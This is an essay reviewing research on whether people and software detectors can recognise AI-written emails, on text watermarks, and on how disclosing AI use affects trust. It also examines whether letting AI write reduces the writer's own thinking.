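Most people in experiments have done little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises the early research, including six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an LLM had written a short self-description. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. They relied on rules of thumb that sound sensible but don't work, such as taking "I" and contractions as signs of a human writer. In other early research, training people to recognise text from GPT-3 raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

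Professionals have also struggled to recognise AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one in which 63 university lecturers read extracts resembling German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't distinguish AI advice from expert advice.

In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news items and rated human and AI text almost identically. Text from small, freely available models was as hard for them to identify as text from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. After about 30 items they became less accurate and called more items fake, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. An investor reading through a full inbox might become more suspicious in the same way.

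People who often use LLMs to write can be much better than others at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to read articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, and an LLM had written the other half to match the headlines of the first. In a first batch of 60, four readers who didn't use LLMs for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five frequent users caught 93% and wrongly flagged only 3%.

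The five frequent users went on to read 300 articles in all. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and the researchers had reworded some of them to avoid detection. The majority vote of the five users was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

Readers who seldom used LLMs were suspicious of fancy words and any neutral tone. Frequent users knew which words LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed that people keep repeating "says", while LLMs switch to "notes" or "explains". They rarely mistook real journalism for AI writing, so experienced readers can apparently distinguish it from an LLM's imitation. This gives some support to Graham, who identifies AI-written emails mainly by their journalistic style.

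But Graham reads alone, and individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One of the five did well until the researchers switched to o1-pro, then caught only 17% of its articles, after relying too much on signs of informality. Another, who had never used Claude and looked mainly for typical AI vocabulary, flagged 30% of the human articles as AI in the batch containing Claude's. Across all the batches, the five readers caught an average of 87% of the AI articles and flagged 5.6% of the human ones. The invented reader in the table, who catches 80% of AI text and flags 5% of human text, is therefore fairly close to a frequent LLM user working alone.

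Russell and colleagues found the first of these five by chance and recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds, so other frequent users may not be as good. The readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who were practically guessing rated their confidence at 4.03 on average, against 4.39 for the frequent users. Graham may well belong with the frequent users, but his "I know" is weak evidence that he does.

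An experiment from November 2026 used text that is more like a founder's email. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3, a small Google model, rework six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants judged one original and three reworked posts. Of their 856 judgements, 49% were right, 38% were wrong and the rest were "don't know".

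When in doubt, participants assumed that a person had written the post. They recognised 67% of the originals as human-written but only 43% of the reworked posts as AI-altered, and they mistook 22% of the originals for AI-altered posts. If 60 of 100 emails were AI-written, a reader with these error rates would flag about 35 emails, including 9 written by people, and miss 34 of the AI-written ones. Participants caught 49% of Claude's versions and 37% of Gemma's. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't help, since participants caught 45% of those posts and 39% of the posts that a model had simply "refined".

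Joos and colleagues recruited LinkedIn users, without requiring any experience of LLMs, and started from only six posts. The reworked posts also kept most of what a person had wanted to say, so they resemble an email that a founder drafts and then asks Claude to improve. Russell and colleagues' AI articles, which an LLM wrote from little more than a headline, are closer to an email that a founder requests in one line. Graham is more likely to recognise the second kind of email, which is probably also the kind he most wants to avoid.

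### Software detectors

Graham could also paste an email into a detector, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written. Researchers test detectors on texts whose origin they know. The human texts usually date from before ChatGPT, and current models generate comparable AI texts. Researchers count how many human texts the detector flags and how many AI texts it misses. They need both numbers because a detector that never flagged anything would make no mistakes on human texts but would miss every AI text.

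Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, given either a simple request or five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Simple AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
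|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

A founder who has an LLM imitate her old emails therefore has some chance of getting past a detector, though that chance depends heavily on the kind of writing. Pangram missed 25% of the imitations of scientists but only 4% of those of bloggers, whose style is probably closer to an email's.

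Pangram's false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6% even though it wrongly flagged none of 495 passages, but larger tests suggest that the rate is much lower. Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). At error rates like these, nearly every email that Pangram labelled fully AI-written would be correctly labelled, even if only 10% of emails were fully AI-written.

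General-purpose LLMs can now detect AI-written text too. In May 2026, the month of Graham's posts, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. By November, asking an LLM had become a good method. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, tested leading models and Pangram 4.1 on the same 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones. Of 9,687 English documents that people had certainly written, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost less than three cents a document.

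The models also judged separately who had written the sentences and who had come up with the ideas, which matters for a founder who dictates her points and lets an LLM write the email. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the LLM's prose in 81% of documents that combined human ideas with AI sentences, and correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99%. The 81% would probably be higher for emails like hers, because the sample included human texts in which an LLM had changed only a few words.

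Human text that an LLM has edited is hard to classify, and researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag it. In one study, an LLM rewrote human abstracts, and Pangram passed 26.5% to 45.2% of them as fully human, depending on the scientific field, which means it flagged about 55% to 74%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), an LLM only lightly edited human abstracts, and Pangram flagged a similar share, 64% to 80%, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The researchers counted a flag as a success in the first study and as a false accusation in the second.

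If a founder writes her own email and asks Claude to tidy it, the email could fail a Pangram check for the same reason, although many people would call it AI-assisted rather than AI-written. A founder who wants to hide that AI wrote an email can put it through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to disguise it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that this reduced detection almost to zero. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, however, Pangram still caught 90% of the disguised articles.

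Length is another limitation. Epoch AI's passages had about 500 words and Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751, but a first email to an investor may have 120, which leaves a detector or a person much less text to judge.

### Writers whom detectors misjudge

A detector with near-perfect average accuracy can still mislabel the work of a writer whose style resembles AI text. Danco ran some of his blog posts from 2019 and 2020 through Pangram, which labelled several of them "70-75% AI Generated". He wrote them before ChatGPT existed, so these are presumably false positives. He suggests, half-jokingly, that an LLM may have learned to write from him.

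His experience is consistent with the test results, because a detector's mistakes may mostly affect a few people. If Pangram wrongly flagged most posts by one blogger in a thousand and none by the others, its overall false positive rate would be at most 0.1%, but that blogger would be flagged repeatedly. A founder in the same position could not clear herself by writing another email in her own style.

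A detector's percentage can mean either the probability that AI wrote a text or the share of the text that looks like AI. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of an instructor who sees the verdict "98% AI-generated" and can't tell which is meant. Pangram divides a long text into stretches and labels each one, so *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scored books by the percentage of stretches that Pangram did not label as human. Danco's 70% to 75% is probably also a share of the text.

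A reader who ignores a detector's "mixed" results will make fewer false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT was released. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels were also counted.

Detection errors have affected second-language writers most. Weixin Liang and colleagues, whose experiment Schnell recounts, ran seven early detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

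Those figures no longer describe the best detectors. The version of Pangram released in May 2026 makes fewer such mistakes on second-language English, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. The single false positive among the 5,000 abstracts is also somewhat reassuring, since many scientists write in English as a second language. But abstracts follow a strict pattern and often have several authors, so they are a poor substitute for a test on emails by founders with limited English.

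Human readers may now be the greater risk to these founders. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment believed that people write more grammatically than LLMs, when people actually make more mistakes. A reader with that belief could mistake a founder's shaky grammar for a sign of AI. Graham instead compares an email with how founders used to write to him, so someone who learned formal English in Lagos, or who used to be a journalist, may seem to be using AI because few people like her wrote to him before.

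### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company builds into its model's choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermarked model chooses between them using a secret key and the preceding few words instead of the usual random number. The reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the choices throughout a text match the key more often than they would by chance.

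Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text so that a machine can identify it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark text from new Claude models worldwide and add watermarks to older models later. InfoQ (2026) reports that this includes text other companies' products get from Claude, so it should cover an email program that uses Claude to write drafts. Google had already added its own watermark, SynthID, to Gemini in 2024, according to *How AI Text Watermarks Work* (Hamamoto, 2026).

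OpenAI first announced a text watermark for ChatGPT on 5 October, only for users in the European Union. Developers elsewhere can switch it on for some models, but it is off by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). So a founder in San Francisco who uses ChatGPT to write to Graham would normally send him text without a watermark.

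Even a watermarked email may be too short to check. With its detector set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake, OpenAI found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) and about 80% of passages half as long. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking*, quotes Xiang Li, who helped develop the method, calling this a "basic limitation" of text watermarks. The EU's voluntary code of practice doesn't ask companies to watermark ordinary prose shorter than 200 tokens, which would exempt many emails.

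Editing weakens the watermark further. In another of OpenAI's tests, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter reduced it to 17%. A founder who carefully rewrites an AI draft may therefore remove the watermark without meaning to. It tends to survive in emails sent unedited, which readers have most reason to resent.

Graham can't currently read the watermark. Anthropic offers its detector only to approved organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to some companies that have legal duties to check for marks. OpenAI restricts its own to approved researchers and expert organisations. With access to Anthropic's detector, he could infer from a positive result that Claude had probably helped with the email, but not how. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that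 the mark can appear even if Claude only proofread or translated a person's text. Anthropic says that proofreading often leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but that a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. An email that a founder wrote in Korean and had Claude translate would therefore carry the same watermark as one she asked Claude to write.

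## Whether disclosure solves the problem

Graham can't be sure who wrote a 120-word email, even if he runs it through a detector, so the simplest solution is for the founder to tell him. She could begin with "Claude wrote this email from my notes." If the only wrong in sending Graham an AI-written email is making him think she chose the words, that line should solve the problem.

### What an honest label removes

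This argument mostly works. The label gives Graham a true belief about who composed the email, so the founder is not misleading him about that or "trying to trick" him. He also no longer has to wonder whether her signature means that she wrote the email or only that she takes responsibility for it, because she has told him.

The label has to come before the text of the email, though. If she puts it under her signature, Graham reads the whole email with the wrong idea of who wrote it, and if he stops halfway he never sees the correction. The label also has to be specific. "Written with the help of AI" is true of an email that Claude checked for spelling and of one that Claude wrote from a single line of instructions. A founder who had Claude write the email and uses that label hoping Graham will think it only checked the spelling is still misleading him.

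Even a clear label corrects only the reader's false belief about who wrote the text. In the British experiment on political paragraphs, AI made writers seem more confident and better educated than they did in their own paragraphs. If the founder labels her email, Graham knows that its confident tone may not be hers, but he still doesn't know how she would have sounded without Claude.

Of the complaints in the posts that Willison copied, only the ones about lying and trickery depend on the founder not saying that Claude wrote the email. Saying so would not weaken Graham's suspicion that she can't write well unaided, or feels she can't. A teenager could also produce the email just as easily with a label. And if it is "hard not to ignore" a text once you realise that AI wrote it, a label in the first line would only make Graham realise sooner.

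Only one of Grunewald's three objections to AI-written text, that it is rude and misleading, is about leaving off the label. The other two are that people do much of their thinking by writing, and that AI prose is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Both apply equally to labelled text. So the founder's label may make her email honest without making Graham any more willing to read it.

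### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested how people react to such admissions in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), a set of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants learned that a person had used AI for a task, and others did not. The tasks included grading students' work, writing a cover letter and producing advertisements. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI.

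Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports how much trust fell for three of the tasks. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who summarised the article, reports that students in the grading experiment also trusted the professor who used AI less than one who had a teaching assistant do the grading. So they can't have objected only to a professor delegating the grading.

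Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting as people in that role should. People lose much more trust by breaking the unwritten rules of a role than they gain by following them. A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, divides legitimacy into three parts and gives the example of a manager who admits to shortlisting job candidates with ChatGPT. Colleagues may find this an unusual way to hire (typicality), suspect the manager of avoiding work (commitment), and doubt that the shortlist reflects the manager's own judgement (authenticity). In an experiment with imaginary cases, disclosing AI use lowered all three, which reduced trust.

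Some of the lost trust may have been undeserved. Participants who heard nothing about AI probably assumed that a person had done all the work. If a founder's label leads Graham to give her less credit for her prose, it has kept him from giving her that credit by mistake.

But two results are hard to explain this way. Trust also fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its output, although such statements take away very little of the credit for the work. Participants also trusted an AI system that did a task alone more than a person who used AI for the same task. Schilke and Reimann suggest that mixing human and AI work leaves people unsure who is responsible for what.

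Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Glessmer reports that a positive attitude to AI softened the reaction, so Graham might react less strongly than most readers, though nothing in his posts suggests that he would.

Staying silent about AI use damages trust more than disclosing it if the truth comes out. Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 1,500 people read AI-generated public health messages. Those who learned at the start that AI had generated the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but they kept their trust in the institution that sent it. Those who learned afterwards trusted the institution much less.

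The early label therefore protects the founder's reputation for honesty, but readers remember less of her message. The lower retention suggests that readers pay less attention to text they know is AI-written, much as Graham says he does.

### Kind messages and unkind ones

A label disclosing AI use might make readers think badly of the sender, or it might only make the message less diagnostic, meaning that readers can learn less from it about what kind of person sent it. An apology is diagnostic of warmth if warm people are much more likely than cold people to send one like it.

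In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested the two possibilities by putting AI labels on both kind and unkind messages. A label should make someone who blames a friend seem even colder if it simply counts against the sender, but less cold if it makes the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like.

In their first study, 119 people imagined receiving a text from John, a friend who had worked with them on a neighbourhood event that went badly. John either apologised or blamed them. For half the participants, the text ended with a note that "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did (W), and how likely a cold person would be to do so (C). The researchers calculated a score for each participant:

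score = W / (W + C)

If someone answered 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one, the score would be 9/12, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message is not evidence of warmth or coldness, and a lower score means it is evidence of coldness.

With the label, the apology's average score fell from 0.75 to 0.50, and the accusation's rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The fall was clear, but the rise, taken alone, was small enough to be chance. There is stronger evidence that the label affected the two messages differently.

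The second study added a message of thanks and a boast, and its 280 participants directly rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Accusation | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem clearly less warm when he apologised or gave thanks, but made no reliable difference when he boasted or blamed. This counts against the idea that people always think worse of someone who uses AI, though only about 35 people read each version, so the study could have missed a small effect for boasts and blame. The content of labelled messages still affected how participants saw John, since they rated him about half a point warmer for a labelled apology than for a labelled accusation.

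Khadpe and colleagues connect this to earlier research by Hohenstein and Jung, who found that people blame a sender less for a conversation that goes badly if AI helped with the messages. They called AI a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A manager could shift some of the blame for a harsh email by adding an AI label, even though the label would be honest about the wording.

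A founder's pitch is meant to leave a good impression, so she has more to lose from a label than the manager does. The label would probably make her seem less competent as well as less warm. Across the four messages, it lowered John's rated competence from 4.70 to 4.09 out of 7. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, participants gave 145 reasons. Of these, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, while only 11 mentioned laziness and nine said that he didn't care about the recipient. An honest label therefore seems to encourage a milder version of Graham's view that people who use AI to write their emails can't write well unaided.

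### How much AI, and for what

A label can also show how much of a text AI wrote. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 Japanese adults rated the author of each of four texts. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of each text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. In fact GPT-4o had written all the texts, with only minor corrections by a person, and the researchers had chosen the percentages and the highlighted sentences at random.

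The more of a text participants believed AI had written, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable they thought its author, and the less interested they were in future contact. Their comments suggest that many distinguished between AI helping the author and AI replacing the author. The most common comment, made 183 times, was that the author had used AI appropriately or that it made no difference. Of those comments, 68% were about texts with a stated AI share below half. Complaints about a lack of effort were mostly about texts with a share of half or more.

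The purpose of the text also mattered. The researchers compared five kinds of writing with factual description, such as an encyclopedia entry. Friendly letters, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, did worst. Ratings of the writer's trustworthiness fell two points further than for factual description on a 36-point scale, and likeability ratings fell nearly four points further on a 42-point scale. For these letters, even a small share of AI writing could be too much. For persuasive texts, which are closest to a pitch, trust fell about as much as for factual ones, and ratings of competence fell less.

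However, the persuasive texts included an apology letter, and one participant doubted it was sincere after learning that AI had written just 10% of it. Graham might react the same way to a pitch that says "I've admired your essays for years", even if he didn't mind AI writing the paragraph on battery prices.

GPT-4o wrote every text, but some participants were told that a text contained no AI writing, and several of them praised the author. One called a report's author intelligent, capable and sincere because they believed a human had written every word. Other participants complained that a text sounded mechanical after they were told that AI had written part of it. These reactions are therefore better evidence of the effect of the disclosed percentage of AI writing than of the quality of the prose.

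Nakano and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as skilled with AI were more tolerant, which partly conflicts with Reimann's statement that familiarity made no difference. But the two teams measured different things, and people who feel skilled with AI may also like it more. Schilke and Reimann found that liking AI did soften the reaction.

The experiment also resembles being found out more than disclosure, because someone else told the participants about the AI after they had formed an opinion of the author. The same might happen if Graham read a founder's email and then ran it through Pangram. The loss might have been smaller if the founder had stated the percentage herself at the top. Asking participants the same questions twice may also have encouraged them to change their answers.

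### Why honest senders lose out

In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, participants found posts with undisclosed AI use about as trustworthy and transparent as the human originals. They rated the posts on a scale from 1 to 5 before the researchers mentioned AI. The average scores of the AI-reworked posts were within 0.02 points of the originals on both measures, and the margin of error makes a true difference of more than about 0.14 points unlikely.

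Participants even rated posts about 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness when the researchers had told the model to add an idea of its own than when it had simply refined the text. A careful reader would want to know about this kind of AI use, because no human author had supplied or checked the added idea. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI did rate the reworked ones lower, but most readers can't recognise such posts reliably enough for this to be much of a deterrent.

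A founder who discloses is therefore certain to lose some trust, while one who conceals loses trust only if someone finds out. Let *d* be the trust she loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount she loses if she conceals and is found out, and *p* the probability of being found out. She loses less trust on average by concealing if *p* × *e* is less than *d*, that is, if *p* is less than *d*/*e*.

Suppose that disclosing lowers trust in her by 16 points, as it did for the professor, and that being found out lowers it by 24, a figure invented for the example. She would then lose less trust on average by concealing if the chance of being found out is below two thirds. The participants in the LinkedIn experiment recognised 43% of the reworked posts, so with readers like them, she would lose about 10 points on average by concealing. The frequent LLM users in Russell and colleagues' experiment caught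 87% of AI articles. With readers like those, she would lose about 21 points on average by concealing, so she would do better to disclose.

A founder who hopes to work with an investor for years has more reason to disclose that she uses AI than someone sending a single request to a stranger, because she will send more emails that could reveal it. If each AI-written email has a 10% chance of revealing it, and the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 emails will.

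Founders have less reason to label their AI-written emails if Graham ignores labelled and unlabelled ones alike. A labelled email would certainly go unread, while an unlabelled one might get past him. He thinks worse of people who he believes are tricking him, but a founder who expects him to ignore her anyway may not care. If he wants founders to be open about using AI, he has to treat a labelled email better than an unlabelled one he recognises as AI-written.

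Honest labels can even help people who use AI without disclosing it. Suppose AI wrote 60 of 100 emails and none are labelled. An email chosen at random has a 40% chance of being human-written. If senders label half of the AI-written emails, 40 of the 70 unlabelled emails are human-written, or 57%. A reader who notices the labels has good reason to trust the unlabelled emails more, including the 30 whose senders are hiding their use of AI.

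Founders who write their own emails can't easily avoid suspicion by saying so, because someone hiding their AI use can just as easily make the same claim. In Niszczota and Grützner's emoji-counting experiment, people who denied using an LLM attracted some suspicion.

In their follow-up, Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust encourages people to hide their use of AI and penalises those who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

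### How many workers hide their AI use

Many workers do hide their AI use. The most recent figures come from the company Use.AI's survey of 13,276 people who use AI at work. Cawley (2026), in *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you*, reports that 36% had hidden their use from coworkers and 21% from their manager. Some may fear for their reputation, while others may want to keep a useful technique to themselves.

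The best-known figure is higher but older. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work* (2025) reports that 57% of employees in a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG admitted concealing how they use AI. The researchers collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page says the study covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries.

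These two surveys do not show that concealment has declined, because they covered different people and concealing *how* one uses AI is broader than hiding *that* one uses it. The result also depends heavily on what the question counts as concealment. Novorésumé (2026) surveyed 1,000 full-time American workers and describes 53% as not transparent about their AI use, but only 23% said that their manager had no idea about it or that they were actively hiding it.

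The News Ghana headline *Quarter Of US Workers Hide AI Use At Work* overstates the article's figures. In that spring 2026 poll of 1,158 American employees, one in four said they would be uncomfortable telling colleagues they had used AI for a task, but some of them may tell colleagues anyway. All these surveys depend on people admitting to a researcher what they hide at work, so the true figures could be higher. Use.AI and Novorésumé have products to sell, and none of the surveys covered emails to investors.

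### Specific statements, shared norms and rules

One proposed remedy is to say exactly what the AI did. A founder who writes "I wrote this in Korean and Claude translated it" tells Graham that she chose the points and their order, and that he shouldn't judge her English by the email. If she writes only "Written with AI", he has to guess what the AI did, and he may guess the worst. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* says that experts widely recommend disclosure, and that some also want people to include the instructions they gave the model. If the founder attached hers, Graham could check her description of what the AI did.

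The evidence for specific statements is mixed. Nakano and colleagues' participants were kinder to authors who were said to have used a little AI than to those said to have used a lot, so saying that her use was light should help a founder. But she would probably still lose some trust, because trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when the AI was used for proofreading. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" both for messages that a person had written with AI assistance and for those that AI had written alone. Ober doesn't report whether a narrow statement did less damage than a vague one, which a founder choosing her wording would need to know. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) notes that little is known about this in news writing either.

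In *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations make disclosure voluntary, make it compulsory and enforce the rule, or build a culture in which people regard AI use as normal. A voluntary policy leaves people with the same incentive to conceal their AI use. A compulsory policy that nobody enforces may be worse, because people who conceal their use benefit from the trust created by the rule while honest people comply.

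Enforcing disclosure requires a way to catch people who don't disclose. Schilke and Reimann suggest AI detectors, which Glessmer calls questionable. Detectors have improved since, but a short email still gives them little text to analyze. An employer can also look at drafts or ask how someone did the work, but Graham has no such authority over founders who write to him for the first time.

A change in norms would deal with the penalty more directly. If an office agreed that AI may draft status reports but not condolence notes, someone who labelled a report as AI-drafted would be admitting nothing unusual. Many workplaces seem to lack such agreements, since one in five employees in a poll reported by News Ghana were unsure what their employer considers acceptable. Glessmer raises the more basic question of whether we should want people to see AI use as legitimate. If Graham is right that he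 learns nothing about a founder from an AI-written pitch, persuading him that such pitches are normal would only make him mind the lost information less. The University of Arizona says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

The law does little to settle the matter for private email. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to watermark the text those systems generate. It requires some users of the systems to disclose AI-generated text, but only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A founder who sends a pitch only to Graham has neither duty. Other countries or American states may have stricter rules, particularly for regulated professions such as medicine. Any rule that did cover private email would be hard to enforce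 as long as recipients can't read the watermarks.

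## Whether letting AI write means thinking less

A founder who tells Graham that Claude wrote her email has been honest with him, but she may have missed some thinking she would have done by writing it herself. Graham made a similar argument in October 2024, about a year and a half before his posts about founders' emails. That argument is about what happens to people who stop writing, so it would apply even to an email that nobody read.

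### "Writes and Write-Nots"

Graham (2024), in *Writes and Write-Nots*, predicts that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write. He argues that writing well is hard because it requires thinking clearly. Yet many jobs require writing, and the most prestigious ones usually require the most. Until recently, people who couldn't write could pay someone or plagiarise, but nearly everyone else had to learn. Graham sees a sign of the pressure to write in the eminent professors caught plagiarising, usually passages so mundane that any halfway decent writer could have produced them.

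AI has now removed almost all of the pressure to write, at school and at work. Graham expects the people who write tolerably well to disappear, leaving only good writers and people who can't write at all. He thinks this matters, unlike the decline in blacksmiths, because "writing is thinking", and there is a kind of thinking that people can do only by writing. He quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport: "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." Graham therefore expects a world divided into "writes and write-nots" to be divided into "thinks and think-nots" as well.

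That conclusion is broader than the premises allow. Even if writing well requires clear thinking, people who write badly may still think clearly. And if one kind of thinking can be done only by writing, someone who stops writing loses only that kind. The conclusion would follow if Lamport were right that nobody really thinks without writing, but his claim is hard to believe if taken literally. Two founders at a whiteboard, working out why their customers keep cancelling, are thinking by any ordinary standard.

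Every's *Writing as a Way of Thinking* (2024), a reply to the essay, makes a similar objection. It says that writing is a valuable way to think but isn't the same as thinking, and it offers managers as a clue to what AI will do. A manager may decide what a report should argue, have someone else draft it, and question the draft. A careful founder does much the same with an LLM, though a colleague is more likely than an LLM to say that the argument doesn't work.

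### The pressure to write

In *AI writing, thinking, and human laziness*, Belshaw paraphrases an earlier thread in which Graham said that it is always safe to bet on human laziness, so most writing would be AI-generated within a year. Graham had therefore connected AI writing with laziness before 2026, but he was making a prediction about people in general, which is milder than accusing the founders who email him of being lazy.

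In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles and varied how much it cost them to ask an AI for help. Participants asked more often when the cost was lower.

But having to write did not always make people think. *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, by a writing teacher, describes students who had learned to satisfy marking schemes and the five-paragraph essay. Well before ChatGPT, they handed in what the teacher calls "writing-related simulations". If much compulsory writing was like this, AI is partly replacing writing that took little thought, and people are losing less than Graham fears.

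Graham's own comparison with physical strength also suggests a milder outcome. Before industrialisation, he writes, most people's jobs made them strong, and now people are strong only if they choose to work out. He expects the same of intelligence: "There will still be smart people, but only those who choose to be." But plenty of people jog twice a week and are moderately fit. If writing follows the same course, many people will write a little and do it tolerably well, though Graham expects this group to disappear.

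The comparison also leaves open why losing the ability would be so bad. Most office workers are weaker than a medieval farmhand, but this rarely hurts them at work because machines do the lifting. Graham has to assume that a founder can't delegate her thinking the way a warehouse delegates lifting to a forklift. That assumption is reasonable as long as she is the one who has to decide whether the plan makes sense.

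### Google Maps

On 25 June 2026, Graham returned to the essay in a reply to the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal. Weisenthal had written that not using LLMs to write would "unfortunately" soon be as incomprehensible to most people as refusing to use Google Maps in a new city. Graham (2026) agreed that writing without LLMs would be uncommon, but said it would be "what all the people who care about thinking well do".

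Weisenthal's comparison with Google Maps gives Graham some support. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which drivers who relied on GPS had poorer spatial memory. A weekend visitor loses nothing important by following directions, but someone moving to the city might want to learn the streets, just as a founder might want to learn her own market. Drivers using Google Maps also choose their own destination, whereas a founder who asks an LLM for a pitch may leave part of her argument up to it.

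Graham's "all" is too strong, since some people who care about thinking well do most of their thinking in conversation or with equations. Even if he is right about who will keep writing, that wouldn't show that writing made them better thinkers. They may keep writing because they already enjoy thinking hard.

### Where the thinking happens

The best argument for writing your own draft is that it exposes problems an outline can hide. Grunewald, who objects to having AI write even a "thoughtful email", quotes the magazine editor Clara Collier. Collier describes struggling with a transition between two points and realising that it won't work because the points don't belong next to each other. She says an LLM given the outline won't stop to consider that the outline may be bad. A founder could first ask it to look for faults in her outline, but she would have to suspect it had some.

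Grunewald also asked Claude Fable 5 for a short paragraph about the smuggling of AI chips. The paragraph described the chips as "compact", although smugglers usually move whole servers, which aren't compact. It also claimed that even the lowest estimates of smuggling involved "enough compute to matter", which Grunewald thinks conveys nothing. Grunewald admits that most of these faults would have been easy to miss for someone who knew the subject less well, but thinks that anyone writing the paragraph unaided would have had to notice where they were confused.

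We can't tell from one paragraph chosen by a critic how often LLMs write this way, but reading a claim does differ from writing it. Suppose the founder wants to tell Graham that her batteries are cheaper. If she writes the sentence herself, she has to decide what they are cheaper than and over how many years, and she may discover that she doesn't know. If Claude writes that they offer "significantly lower lifetime costs", she can agree without having decided either.

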